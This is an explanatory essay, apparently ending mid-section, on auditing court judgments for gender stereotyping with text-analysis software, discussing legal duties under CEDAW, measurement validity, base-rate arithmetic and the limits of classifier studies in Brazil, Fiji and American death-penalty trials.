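# Auditing courts and public institutions with text-analysis software, and the bias of the measuring tools

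## Why the language of courts is a human-rights matter, and how software measures it

Researchers, lawyers and campaign groups use software to search judgments, hearing transcripts and official reports in bulk for signs that a public institution treats people unequally. The methods come from natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. Much of the work on courts concerns gender, especially what judges write about women who report violence. The software helps people find and describe problems in an institution, but does not decide cases.

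An English family case contains the kind of passage that such software ought to find. In August 2019 a judge in London heard a father's application for an order on contact with his child. The mother said that in 2016 he had twice had sex with her without her consent. The judge found that she had consented both times. He observed that on the first occasion "the mother did nothing physically to stop the father", and he did not see why on the second she "could not, should not, have made life difficult for the father". In *JH v MF* (2020), Ms Justice Russell of the High Court allowed the mother's appeal and ordered a retrial. She held that English law does not require a person to resist physically to show a lack of consent, and that the judge had used "obsolescent concepts".

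People who knew the courts suspected that family judges often reasoned as this one had. Many commentators were "shocked rather than surprised", according to The Transparency Project's *That judgment and what people have said about it* (2020). An open letter, reported in Local Government Lawyer's *Lawyers and women's rights charities call for family court judge's cases to be reviewed* (2020), asked for a review of the judge's other cases and for mandatory training on consent. Russell noted that family judges, unlike those who try sexual offences in the criminal courts, did not have to take such training, which is a reason to suspect that the problem went beyond one judge.

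None of this shows how common such reasoning is, because an appeal court hears only the cases that somebody had the money and courage to bring. To measure the rate, researchers would have to collect judgments whether or not anyone had complained about them, and check each one against a definition that two readers would apply in the same way.

### The legal duties on courts

A judge's choice of words is a legal matter chiefly because of the Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination against Women (CEDAW), which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 1979 and which now has 189 states as parties. Article 2 commits those states to protect women from discrimination through their national tribunals, and to ensure that public authorities and institutions do not discriminate. Article 5 obliges them to work to change social and cultural patterns in order to eliminate prejudices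 and practices based on the inferiority of either sex or on stereotyped roles. The treaty defines discrimination by its effect or its purpose, so a ruling can breach it even if the judge meant no harm. This definition suits text audits because a text is poor evidence of intention.

The CEDAW Committee, the expert body that monitors the treaty, applied these duties to the justice system in its General Recommendation No. 33 (2015). It warned that stereotyping leads to decisions based on preconceived beliefs and myths instead of relevant facts, and that judges often hold women to rigid standards of proper behaviour and penalise those who depart from them. Ortego (2026) reports in *CEDAW at 45* that the committee adopted General Recommendation No. 41, on gender stereotypes, in October 2026. These recommendations are authoritative interpretations of the treaty, but they do not bind states as the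 treaty does.

Most of the literature on harmful stereotypes in law relies on the legal scholars Rebecca Cook and Simone Cusack. *Gender Bias Detection in Court Decisions* (Benatti, Severi and colleagues, 2024) summarises their account. A stereotype is a generalised view or preconception about a group, and a person stereotypes someone by assuming that she fits this view because she belongs to the group, whatever she is like herself. People do this constantly, to make the world simpler and more predictable. Some stereotypes are flattering and some reflect real statistics, but a stereotype is harmful when it degrades women, adds to their burdens or keeps them from a right or a benefit. In *JH v MF*, the mother lost her credibility as a witness because of the generalisation that a woman who does not want sex will fight.

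Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal, and Article 14 forbids discrimination in the enjoyment of the Convention's other rights. In *Carvalho Pinto de Sousa Morais v. Portugal* (2017), a Portuguese court had cut the damages of a woman injured in surgery, remarking that sex mattered less to her at fifty, with two children, than it would have when she was younger. In a very small audit, the European Court of Human Rights compared this ruling with two Portuguese rulings on male patients, in which the judges had not reduced damages because of age, and found discrimination.

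The Inter-American Court of Human Rights had taken a similar approach in *Atala Riffo and Daughters v. Chile* (2012). Chile's Supreme Court had taken three girls from their mother, who lived with another woman, and given custody to the father, citing confusion over sexual roles and the risk that others would shun the children. The Inter-American Court held that Chile had violated the right to equality. It reasoned that a court may not use speculation or stereotypes about a parent to determine a child's best interests, and that it needs evidence of what the parent actually does and of harm to the child.

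In both cases, a close reading of a single judgment was enough to decide whether the state had wronged a particular person. The CEDAW Committee makes a broader claim when it writes of a "structural context of discrimination", and a handful of notorious judgments are not enough to support it.

### Language, outcome and procedure

*JH v MF* involved biased language, a disputed outcome and an unfair hearing. An auditor has to distinguish these because each leaves different evidence.

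To assess a judge's language, a reader needs the text, enough of the surrounding text to be fair to the judge, and an account of the stereotype at work. The law also requires this fairness. Russell reminded herself of Lord Hoffmann's warning that a judge could always have expressed his reasons better, especially in a judgment delivered on the spot, and that appeal courts should resist "narrow textual analysis". The judge in this case had finished delivering his judgment at 17:55, after closing submissions that began at 16:45 the same day. Russell also had to read the judgment as a whole, whereas most software analyses individual passages.

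An outcome is biased if the court would have decided otherwise had the person belonged to another group. No single judgment can show this, because nobody sees the same case decided twice. The successful appeal does not show it either, since Russell held the decision unsafe and sent the case back without finding that the assaults had happened. Evidence of biased outcomes has to come from many comparable cases, ideally from a court that assigns cases to judges at random.

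The mother, a vulnerable witness, had asked to testify from behind a screen. At the hearing, the judge put her in the lawyers' row instead of the witness box, and as a result failed to hear significant parts of her evidence. He then let the father testify from the same row, next to a lay helper who could assist him with his answers. He also repeatedly interrupted the mother's barrister during closing submissions. Trial judgments seldom record such details. Russell drew partly on the barrister's notes, and the court's recording had not picked up the mother's evidence.

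Biased language and unequal outcomes can occur separately. Benatti and colleagues point out that a valid decision with a legitimate outcome can contain biased language, which they still think is worth detecting because it taints what should be an impartial and well-reasoned response. A careful judge can also reach an unequal result without using biased language. Text-analysis software measures only the language of judgments, so assessing outcomes or procedure requires additional data.

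### Reading by hand and reading by machine

Legal scholars have long studied judicial stereotyping by reading judgments closely. According to Benatti and colleagues, the quantitative studies among these cover tens of documents, or at most a few hundred. Hayton, Quinlan and Sayer, for example, annotated 91 English family judgments by hand for *Breaking Bias, Building Justice*. Larger samples take too much labour to read this way. One collection of American case law that researchers have searched for gender bias holds more than 6.7 million decisions. At twenty minutes each, a single reader would need some 1,200 working years, and a careful study has at least two people read each text to see whether they agree. Small samples can show that a kind of reasoning exists and what forms it takes, but they are too small for comparing courts, years or judges.

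One way software extends the reading is through a classifier, a program that assigns a text to a category, such as "contains a gender stereotype" or "does not". Trained readers first label a few hundred or a few thousand passages. The researchers then take a language model that has already learned general patterns from a large body of text and train it further on the labelled passages, which is called fine-tuning. The program can then label the rest of the collection. Benatti and colleagues did this with Brazilian rulings on domestic violence.

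Researchers can compute word statistics without labelling any text. They may count how often a court applies a certain adjective to mothers and to fathers. They may also use a word embedding, which represents each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts lie close together, to measure whether "mother" lies nearer to "hostile" than "father" does. A topic model sorts the vocabulary of a collection into recurring themes. These methods suit comparisons between whole collections but reveal little about any one passage. A count of the word "anxious" in *JH v MF*, for example, would not distinguish between its different uses. The trial judge called the mother "anxious" and "neurotic" as a reason to doubt her. In a safeguarding letter on the court file, the word was sympathetic, and Russell used it when explaining that the mother's anxiety was unsurprising given how the judge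 had handled the hearing.

The newest approach is to prompt a large language model (LLM), a model trained on large amounts of text that can follow written instructions. The researcher gives the model a definition of stereotyping and a passage, and the model returns a label, often with a reason. This replaces most of the labelling by hand, but the researcher still needs some expert labels to check how often the model is wrong.

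### Counting a tool's errors

Suppose that experts have read 100 passages and found 10 of them biased, and that a tool then labels the same 100.

| | Experts: biased | Experts: unbiased | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags the passage | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Tool does not flag it | 2 | 81 | 83 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly biased passages that the tool flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Specificity is the share of unbiased passages that it does not flag, here 81 of 90, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged passages that are truly biased, here only 8 of 17, or 47%. The base rate is the share of all passages that are truly biased, here 10 of 100, or 10%.

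Overall accuracy is close to useless for judging how well a tool detects rare faults. The tool is right on 89 passages out of 100, but a program that never flagged anything would be right on 90.

Precision also depends heavily on the base rate. Suppose the same tool, with the same sensitivity and specificity, is run on 1,000 passages of which only 10 are biased. It still correctly flags 8 of them, but it also wrongly flags 99 of the other 990, so precision drops to about 7%. A tool that performed well on a test set with many biased passages can therefore produce mostly false alarms on ordinary judgments.

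The share of flagged passages is also an unreliable estimate of the base rate, because the same tool can overstate bias when it is rare and understate it when it is common. In the table, the tool flags 17% of passages when only 10% are biased. If half the passages were biased, it would flag 40 correctly and 5 wrongly out of every 100, for a total of 45% instead of 50%.

### From a construct to a measure

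All these figures rest on the assumption that the experts' column is correct. The usual measurement framework for checking that assumption comes from *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019), which brought ideas from psychology, education research and political science to computer scientists.

Jacobs and Wallach start from the construct, the abstract quality a study wants to measure. Researchers cannot directly observe teacher effectiveness or the risk that a defendant will reoffend, so they infer it from things they can observe, which requires assumptions. In the simplest model, a measurement equals the true value plus an error. If the errors scatter evenly around zero, the average of many measurements approaches the true value. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of heights on dating websites, where men and women both overstate their height, but men do so more often and by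 more. Averaging a million such profiles gives stable estimates, but the heights are too high and the gap between men and women is too large. Similarly, analyzing millions of court judgments removes the random error but not the systematic error.

Judicial gender bias is a construct in this sense. A study might measure it by the share of a judge's passages that a classifier flags as stereotyped. That choice may be reasonable, but no computation can justify it. Radford and Joseph (2020) make the same point about political leanings in *Theory In, Theory Out*. They know of no technical tool for deciding whether votes or the sentiment of tweets better show who is a conservative. Deciding that requires a theory of what a conservative is. Likewise, auditing courts requires a theory of bias before choosing a model.

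Jacobs and Wallach then test two properties. One is reliability, which means that similar inputs give similar outputs, including at different times. They cite a New York teacher with 26 years' experience who scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. An auditor of courts can easily check reliability by giving the tool the same passage twice, or changing only the parties' initials, and seeing whether the label stays the same. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the framework to LLMs that judge texts, where this check matters because an LLM can answer the same prompt differently on different runs. Jacobs and Wallach leave out agreement between human raters because they consider it less relevant to quantitative methods. It is relevant to auditing courts, though, because the labels come from human readers and any disagreement among them passes into the tool. Any such study should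 therefore include inter-annotator agreement, usually corrected for agreement expected by chance.

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the construct and not something else. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects. The first, *face validity*, is a rough check of whether the results look plausible. If a lawyer reads the twenty passages that a tool scores highest, and the remark about not physically stopping the father ranks far below them, the results fail this check.

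*Content validity* is the extent to which a measure covers the whole construct, which is hard to establish for "bias" because people disagree about what the word means. A judge might count as biased if he relies on any stereotype about women, or only if he treats mothers and fathers differently. Jacobs and Wallach call such constructs essentially contested and ask researchers to state which understanding they are measuring, because the disagreement is about values and a better classifier cannot settle it. Coverage is a problem even after that choice. Much of Russell's criticism concerned omissions, since the judge gave no adequate reasons for preferring the father's evidence, made little use of the police records and reached no findings on the father's abusive language. A tool that scores the sentences in a judgment will miss what the judge left out. Content validity also depends on how the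 parts are combined, for instance whether one grave passage should count as much as ten mild ones.

A measure has *convergent validity* if it agrees with other, already validated measures of the same thing, such as fresh labels from experts who had no part in building the tool. Agreement between two classifiers trained on the same labels would be weak evidence of this. Jacobs and Wallach raise the same problem with scores for the risk of reoffending, which agree with one another partly because they all use arrests as a stand-in for crimes.

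*Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020), a study of search rankings, sums up *discriminant validity* in a question: "What else is the measurement capturing?" In judgments, it is most likely to be the subject of the case. A classifier may learn that passages about rape are often labelled "biased" and then flag any passage about rape. It may also flag quotations. Russell's judgment repeats the trial judge's words at length in order to condemn them, and a program that doesn't distinguish between speakers would wrongly flag her as biased. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) points to comparable mistakes in earlier research, citing work that catalogued many badly built measures in CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, two collections of sentences for testing language models for stereotypes.

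A measure has *predictive validity* if it predicts something relevant that was not used to construct it. For example, judgments with high scores should be overturned on appeal more often on grounds like Russell's, though this test is weak because appeals are few and selective. A measure has *hypothesis validity* if its scores support well-founded expectations about the construct. If training on consent changes how family judges reason, scores should fall after it. If they stay flat, the researcher must decide whether the training or the measure failed.

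The last kind of validity, *consequential validity*, concerns what happens when people use the measure. Jacobs and Wallach describe teachers who taught to the test once their jobs depended on test scores. Suppose a ministry ranked judges by their share of flagged passages. A judge could improve his score by leaving out the sentence about physical resistance while still disbelieving the mother for the same reason. An appeal court would then have less evidence of his reasoning.

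## Classifiers trained on judgments labelled by experts

In Brazil, Benatti and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on appeal rulings of the São Paulo state Court of Justice, and published enough detail for outsiders to judge how meaningful its scores are. The rulings date from 2012 to 2019 and form two sets, one of 1,604 decisions in domestic-violence cases and one of 49 decisions about parental alienation, which in Brazilian law means interfering with a child's psychological development so that the child rejects a parent. The researchers consider the concept scientifically unsound, and cite earlier work on its use in court against women who report that a relative has abused their child.

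### Labelling the São Paulo decisions

The researchers labelled 160 randomly chosen domestic-violence decisions, a tenth of the set, and all 49 parental-alienation decisions. Benatti, who has a background in law and computer science, marked the biased statements. Severi, who is an expert in law and human rights, and a third researcher supplied guidelines and reviewed the results. Nobody else labelled the texts independently, so the paper reports no inter-annotator agreement, and the classifiers could at best learn to reproduce one reader's judgment.

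A statement counted as biased if it rested on the judge's perception of how the parties' gendered traits mattered, rather than on evidence, results or statute. Examples from the domestic-violence cases include stressing that the aggression was mutual or that the victim had gone back to the man. Examples from the parental-alienation cases include calling a mother "self-centered" or a father's reputation "unblemished". Describing a defendant as "prone to crime" also counted. Benatti and colleagues concede that this is not a gender stereotype in itself, but include it because they think judges tend to dismiss claims of violence unless the man seems dangerous.

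This definition is hard to apply with software. Whether "the aggression was mutual" is a prejudice or a finding of fact depends on the witness statements and medical reports. A classifier that receives a few sentences of the judgment has neither, so it can only learn what biased remarks usually look like.

By this definition, about 18% of the labelled domestic-violence decisions (roughly 29) and 26% of the parental-alienation decisions (roughly 13) contained bias. The model therefore had few biased decisions to learn from.

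### Training the model

The researchers used BERTimbau, a Brazilian Portuguese version of the language model BERT. BERT converts a passage into numbers, from which a final layer can compute a label. It accepts at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, and court decisions are much longer, so the researchers cut the text into chunks of a few sentences each. They trained the model only on the chunks that a domain expert would consider relevant. Biased remarks, for instance, tend to appear in the middle of a decision, while the verdict is usually at the beginning or end.

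The researchers then split the labelled data into a training set (72%), a validation set (18%) and a test set (10%). They trained the model on the first, compared versions of it on the second, and kept the third for a final check.

To make up for the shortage of examples, the researchers used data augmentation, creating artificial training texts from real ones. Each time a training chunk came up, the program replaced each of its words with a synonym with a set probability, skipping common words such as articles and prepositions. The researchers tried probabilities of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1. For unbiased chunks, the synonyms came from a general Portuguese dictionary. For biased chunks, the program first looked in a dictionary that the researchers had built around the words most associated with bias in the labelled texts.

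They fine-tuned the model in two ways, training either only the final layer or the last five layers. They measured performance by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. A program that never flags anything would score only 50% on this measure. Training five layers worked better on both sets, with a best validation score of 88.86% on domestic violence and 95.83% on parental alienation, compared with 74.52% and 87.90% when only the final layer was trained.

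### How much the scores mean

Benatti and colleagues warn that their test sets were too small for statistically significant results, and that they therefore cannot assess how well the models would generalise. They call the work a proof of concept and do not endorse using it indiscriminately. The published scores all come from the training and validation sets. Each is the best of 20 epochs (passes through the training data), and the 88.86% is also the best of eight training runs. Reporting the highest of 160 measurements on the same validation set makes a model look better than it is.

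The parental-alienation results include tables that give correct and incorrect labels as percentages. Every percentage is a multiple of 1/38, which implies that the validation set had just 38 chunks, 24 biased and 14 unbiased. The deeper model correctly labelled 22 of the biased chunks and 13 of the unbiased ones, a balanced accuracy of 92.3%. The headline figure is higher, at 95.83%, because it comes from the epoch with the best score, while the table comes from the epoch with the lowest training or validation loss (a measure of error). Labelling the remaining unbiased chunk correctly would have raised the table's result to exactly 95.83%. The choice of epoch matters more for the lighter model, which has a balanced accuracy of 76.5% in the table and a reported best of 87.90%.

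Even if the chunks were independent, 22 correct out of 24 would be compatible with a true sensitivity of about 74% to 98%, and 13 out of 14 with a true specificity of about 69% to 99%.

The chunks were probably not independent. Chunks from one ruling share names, facts and a judge's turns of phrase, so if some are in the training set and others in the validation set, a model can use those details to get the label right without learning anything about stereotypes. Benatti and colleagues do not say whether they kept all the chunks of a decision on the same side of the split, but the score is weak evidence either way. If the 38 validation chunks were 18% of the total, there were about 210 chunks, and the 13 or so biased decisions supplied perhaps ten biased chunks each. If the researchers shuffled the chunks before splitting them, almost every biased decision would have ended up on both sides.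 If they split by decision, the validation set would have held about nine decisions, of which probably two or three were biased, and the measured sensitivity would reflect the wording of those two or three rulings.

The deeper models also reached 100% accuracy on the training data in all eight runs, after 8 to 14 epochs. A large network can do this by memorising a small set of texts, which is called overfitting. On the domestic-violence set, the best validation score was 11 points below the training accuracy, and the researchers list overfitting among the problems to fix.

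The synonym dictionaries are another concern because only biased chunks received words from the special dictionary. A model could learn to treat those words as signs of bias wherever they appear, including in a judge's neutral summary of the evidence. The researchers did not alter the validation texts, so the model could not raise its score simply by spotting replaced words. But they built the special dictionary from "the annotated biased chunks" and do not say whether they excluded the validation chunks. If they included them, some information about the correct answers got into the training. Using the general dictionary for both classes would have avoided the problem.

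Augmentation with synonyms did not help consistently. In the deeper runs on domestic violence, the best score was 85.74% without synonyms, 88.86% with a replacement probability of 0.3, and 85.74% again when the program replaced every word it could. On parental alienation the score rose from 87.90% to 95.83%, but with 38 chunks that gain is about three more correct labels.

It is also unclear whether the models would work on other rulings. The training texts all come from one state's appeal court and predate 2021, when Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ) drafted its *Protocol for Adjudicating from a Gender Perspective*, a guide for judges. If judges have since changed their vocabulary, a model trained on the older wording may miss newer forms of the same reasoning. Researchers who accept the conditions on use can test this with both sets, which Benatti has deposited as *Revealing Gender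 Biases in (TJSP) Court Decisions with Natural Language Processing* (2023).

In an expert paper for UN Women, Buchman (2025) left out all these reservations. She wrote that language models in Brazil detect gender bias in court decisions "with 88.86% accuracy", revealing systematic patterns such as the portrayal of women as emotional. Benatti and colleagues gave "prone to emotional outbursts" as an example of bias when describing how they labelled the texts, so a human reader, rather than the classifier, had identified it.

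### From flagged chunks to flagged decisions

Benatti and colleagues split each decision into chunks, run the model on each one, and label the whole decision biased if the model flags any chunk. This is sensible as a legal rule, since one stereotype can taint a judgment, but it greatly increases false alarms.

Suppose the model has specificity *s* on a single chunk and its errors on different chunks are independent. It passes all *n* chunks of a clean decision with probability *sⁿ*, so it wrongly flags the decision with probability 1 − *sⁿ*. With a specificity of 95% and 20 chunks, that probability is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

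| Chunks in a clean decision | Wrongly flagged at 95% specificity | Wrongly flagged at 99% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% |
| 40 | 87% | 33% |

To keep false alarms at 5% for decisions of 20 chunks, the model would need a specificity of about 99.7% on each chunk, and 14 unbiased examples are too few to establish a figure that high.

Errors within a decision are unlikely to be fully independent. If the model tends to mislabel one judge's phrasing, false alarms will cluster in that judge's decisions, and the overall share of wrongly flagged decisions will be smaller than in the table. But 95% may be too high. The deeper model correctly labelled 13 of 14 unbiased parental-alienation chunks, or 93%, and those came from passages that an expert had considered relevant. On a complete decision, the model also has to label procedural history, quoted statutes and other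 material that the researchers had kept out of its training.

Suppose an audit covers 1,000 decisions of 20 chunks each, and 180 of the decisions are biased, the same share as in the labelled domestic-violence sample. If each biased decision has one biased chunk, and the model has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% on single chunks, it would flag about 173 of the 180 biased decisions and 526 of the 820 clean ones. An auditor who counted flags would report that 70% of the decisions were biased when the true share was 18%, and only a quarter of the flagged decisions would be biased.

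Comparisons between judges would also be misleading. By the figures in the table, a judge whose decisions are 40 chunks long would appear almost four times as biased as one whose decisions are five chunks long, even if neither had ever used a stereotype.

Requiring two flagged chunks before flagging a decision would reduce the share of clean decisions that are flagged from 64% to 26%. But the tool would then catch only about 58% of decisions with a single biased chunk, instead of 96%. It would be safer to have a person read every flagged chunk and use the model to decide what to read first.

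The classifier may not be necessary for measuring how common biased language is. The researchers chose the 160 domestic-violence decisions at random, so the labels alone give an estimate of about 18% for the whole set of 1,604 (roughly 13% to 25% with the margin of error). That estimate depends on one reader's understanding of bias, but so does the classifier. A trained model becomes useful for finding the other biased decisions, or for comparing groups too small for a random sample to cover.

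### Labels on whole documents in Fiji

In an earlier project, *Detecting Evidence of Gender Discrimination in Fijian Court Documents* (2020), Sexton and Tozzi had labels for whole documents and had to work out which passages justified them. They used a collection of 13,384 Fijian court documents on many subjects from the International Center for Advocates against Discrimination (ICAAD), a non-governmental organisation. ICAAD's experts had labelled 809 of the documents, all from cases of gender-based violence, and found discrimination in 58% of those.

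The Fijian labels generally required more than an offensive remark. A document counted as discriminatory if the court had used outdated customs or ideas about gender roles to justify a lighter sentence. One such custom is *bulubulu*, in which the offender's side offers valuable goods in return for forgiveness. Men usually conduct it among themselves, and it does not address the woman's right to justice. This definition captures the harm more directly than the Brazilian one because it connects the language to what the court did. It also requires a classifier to connect a remark about, say, a breadwinner with a sentence reduction that may come paragraphs later.

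Sexton and Tozzi tried several ways of fitting long documents into a BERT model. Using only the last 512 tokens gave 74% accuracy, compared with 64% for the first 512, probably because Fijian judges tend to discuss mitigating factors near the end. They also cut documents into overlapping chunks and gave every chunk the label of its document, which labelled many harmless passages as discriminatory. They got better results by computing a representation of each chunk and combining these into one prediction for the document, but the best such model reached only 71%. Longformer, a model designed for longer texts, also reached 71%, though their hardware could not handle its full input length.

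Two convolutional neural networks, an older kind of model that detects short telling phrases, classified 63% and 64% of the documents correctly. These scores are modest, since a program that labelled every document discriminatory would be right about 59% of the time. The networks' F1 scores, which combine precision and sensitivity, were 0.71 and 0.73, slightly below the 0.74 that such a program would get.

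A much simpler method, which weighs individual words by how strongly they are associated with each label, performed well. It achieved an accuracy of 70%, with a reported precision of 90% and a sensitivity of 66%. That precision would make it attractive for an audit, because Sexton and Tozzi consider it worse to accuse a court wrongly than to miss a case. But in a set where 59% of documents are discriminatory, a precision of 90% and a sensitivity of 66% imply an accuracy of about 76%, not 70%. Someone should rerun the experiment before relying on the 90%.

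Sexton and Tozzi also checked which words drove the predictions by deleting words from an invented sentence in which a judge reduces a man's punishment because he is his family's sole breadwinner. The simple method gave weight to both the breadwinner argument and the reduction. One of the neural networks classified the sentence wrongly, although it had treated the phrase about reducing the punishment as a sign of discrimination. One invented sentence is only an illustration, but an auditor could easily repeat the check on real passages.

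They concluded that the labelled set was too small and that experts should mark the offending sentences, as Benatti and colleagues later did. More labels of the same kind would not be enough to analyse the full collection, because the 809 documents all concern gender-based violence and most of the other 12,575 may not. The smaller set contains no examples that would train a model to distinguish discrimination from ordinary legal language in a land dispute, for instance.

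ICAAD continued to rely on human reviewers. For its *Fiji TrackGBV Country Report 2000 2021* (2023), trained reviewers, most of them lawyers at partner firms, screened 5,000 cases and analysed the 2,492 that met the criteria. ICAAD then had 1,860 of these reviewed a second time. HURIDOCS, a group that makes software for human-rights documentation, says in an account of related work, *Applying machine learning to detect judicial bias in the Pacific Islands*, that ICAAD's reviewers record more than 30 variables per case, including the victim's age and the final sentence. Researchers can use these variables to examine whether discriminatory reasoning is associated with shorter sentences, which they cannot do with a classifier's yes-or-no label alone.

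### Linguistic models and newer tools

In *Deteção de linguagem tendenciosa em decisões judiciais*, a Portuguese team (Pinto, Warrot and colleagues, 2021) examined appeal rulings on violence against women for grammatical signs of bias, leaving the classifier for later. They looked at words that soften or intensify a claim, expressions that indicate how the speaker knows something, and "yes, but" constructions in which a judge concedes a point and then argues against it. This method could catch a ruling that acknowledges a beating and then turns to the wife's behaviour, even if the ruling contains no insulting words.

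All these features are signs of subjectivity, meaning that the text shows the writer's own attitude. Pinto and colleagues argue that bias normally comes with subjectivity but that subjectivity often occurs without bias. For example, a judge who calls an assault "brutal" is being subjective but may be describing it accurately. A tool that flagged subjective language would therefore find many biased passages but have low precision, because it would also flag many unbiased ones. Pinto and colleagues give examples but no detection scores, and they leave the automatic tool to future studies.

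Giosa, Schiaffino and colleagues (2023), in *Detección de sesgos en razón del género en decisiones judiciales*, proposed moving towards language processing to detect gender bias in Spanish-language judgments. Ratovicius and Tommasel (2026), one of whom also worked on the 2023 paper, review 65 studies on bias detection, compact language models and legal text in *Distilling Multilingual Models for Few-Shot Gender-Bias Detection in Spanish Judicial Texts*. They classify about 85% of the studies as theoretical, but their search terms required the phrase "knowledge distillation", so the review is a poor guide to how many working court classifiers exist.

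Distillation means training a small model to imitate a large one. Ratovicius and Tommasel favour it, and consider LLMs unworkable, because courts have few labels, little computing power and confidential files that they cannot send to an outside company. Calling LLMs unworkable seems too strong, because a court that can afford the hardware can run an openly available LLM on its own machines. Distillation also has a drawback for audits, since the small model may copy the large one's mistakes.

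They also recommend counterfactual tests, in which a researcher changes the gender of the people in a passage and checks whether the label changes. In Spanish, the researcher must change articles and adjectives as well as names, because they have to agree with the noun. If the swap leaves grammatical errors, the label may change because of those errors rather than the gender.

LLMs could also help at an earlier stage, by finding the passages worth checking. Chih (2025), in *Making Judicial Reasoning Visible*, trained one on criminal judgments from Taiwan's High Court and Supreme Court to separate statements of law, the weighing of evidence, and the application of law to the facts. It was right about 70% of the time. *Unlocking Criminal Court Decisions* (2026) also deals with extracting information from criminal judgments for research. If auditors could search only the passages where the judge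 weighs a woman's testimony, they would check fewer chunks per decision and so have fewer chances of a false alarm. But a classifier with 70% accuracy would discard many of the relevant passages.

Replacing the expert labels with an LLM's is riskier. In *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection* (2026), all the models tested were less likely to label an account as partner violence when the perpetrator was a woman. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) reports that all 19 models tested changed their labels depending on the writer's dialect. A classifier trained on such labels could learn the LLM's stereotypes, and auditors could then mistake them for the judges' own.

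## Studies that set expert readers beside a model

In two recent projects, experts read court documents for bias and a model processed the same texts, so each set of labels could expose mistakes in the other. One covered American death-penalty trials. The other covered family courts in England and Wales, and its headline figure reached Parliament and the press.

### Eight death-penalty trials

*Automate or Assist?* (Wen-Yi, Adamson and colleagues, 2024) examines how people in American courtrooms talked about women on trial in death-penalty cases. The team, from Cornell University, included death-penalty lawyers and computer scientists. They obtained the trial transcripts of all 47 cisgender women on death row in January 2024, largely by asking defence lawyers, since a transcript can cost thousands of dollars. They chose the eight whose scans had converted most cleanly into text, which total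 about 2.8 million words.

Two of the lawyers read the prosecution's case closely and listed its themes, and graduate assistants with legal backgrounds then labelled the eight transcripts in full. Four themes went to the model: descriptions of the defendant's emotions (or lack of them), attacks on her sexual behaviour, portrayals of her as greedy, deceitful or evil, and portrayals of her as a bad mother.

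The labelling took more than 300 hours, not counting training and weekly meetings. At that pace the other 39 transcripts would take almost 1,500 hours more. Only one assistant labelled each transcript, so inter-annotator agreement could not be measured. Some assistants marked single sentences, while others marked whole exchanges, including answers such as "yes" and "no".

All the defendants were women sentenced to death, so these transcripts cannot show whether prosecutors call men greedy or remorseless less often, or whether such language makes a death sentence more likely.

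Wen-Yi and colleagues fine-tuned LEGAL-BERT, a version of BERT for legal text, once for each theme. The model processed the text in ten-sentence windows, moving forward one sentence at a time, and a sentence's score was the average over the ten windows that contained it. Consecutive sentences scoring above 0.5 became one flagged passage. A second program, which works out whom a pronoun refers to, removed passages that did not seem to be about the defendant.

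The researchers trained the model on seven transcripts and tested it on the eighth, repeating this until they had tested it on every transcript. In each round, no trial was in both the training and the test data, whereas the Brazilian team may have split single rulings between the two.

| Theme | Sentences marked by assistants | Average share of a transcript | Precision (passages) | Sensitivity (sentences) |
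|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 255 | 0.136% | 15.1% | 48.4% |
| Sexual behaviour | 339 | 0.174% | 12.6% | 34.1% |
| Greedy, deceitful or evil | 793 | 0.337% | 27.2% | 28.7% |
| Bad mother | 148 | 0.064% | 6.3% | 24.6% |

### Why most of the flags were wrong

The main reason is the low base rate. Suppose that 0.3% of sentences are biased and a tool has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%. Of 10,000 sentences, 30 are biased, and the tool flags 24 of them. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,970, or about 100. Only 24 of its 124 flags, about 19%, are therefore right.

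For a base rate *b*, the general formula is:

precision = (sensitivity × *b*) / (sensitivity × *b* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *b*))

| Base rate | Precision at 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity |
|---|---|
| 10% | 90% |
| 1% | 45% |
| 0.3% | 19% |
| 0.064% (the "bad mother" theme) | 5% |

The tool would need a specificity of about 99.8% for half its flags to be right at a base rate of 0.3%. The same arithmetic explains why the rarest theme in the study had the lowest precision, although the study's figures are not directly comparable with these because they are based on passages instead of sentences.

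The model's training probably added to the false alarms. Because biased windows were scarce, the researchers kept only three unbiased windows for each biased one. In a real transcript, if 0.3% of sentences are biased and no two are close together, only about 3% of the ten-sentence windows contain one. The odds that a window is biased are then about eleven times lower than in training. If the model's scores were accurate probabilities for the training mix, a window scoring 0.5 would have only about a 9% chance of being biased in a real trial, and one scoring 0.9 about a 45% chance. The researchers partly allowed for this by keeping only passages with at least one sentence about the defendant that scored above 0.9.

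Low precision is tolerable when a person reads every flag. In the worked example, a reader would check 124 sentences instead of 10,000 and find 24 of the 30 biased ones. Low sensitivity is worse for this purpose, and the lawyers on the team said they would rather read irrelevant passages than miss relevant ones. LEGAL-BERT found fewer than half of the marked sentences in every theme. Part of that shortfall arose because some assistants had marked "yes" and "no" answers, which nobody would want a model to find.

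### Lawyers reread the disagreements

The researchers had so far treated the assistants' labels as correct. They then asked three lawyers on the team, all of whom had defended clients in capital trials, to reread 116 passages on which the model's label differed from an assistant's. The model alone had flagged 88 of these, and an assistant alone had flagged the other 28. The lawyers knew that the labels differed, but learned which was the model's only after deciding.

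They changed 36 of the 116 labels to match the model, adding 31 and removing 5. They kept the assistant's label on 66 and could not agree on the remaining 14. This took about three hours.

| Theme | Flagged only by the model | Lawyers agreed with the flag | Marked only by an assistant | Lawyers removed the mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 22 | 16 | 6 | 0 |
| Sexual behaviour | 24 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
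| Greedy, deceitful or evil | 24 | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Bad mother | 18 | 2 | 8 | 1 |

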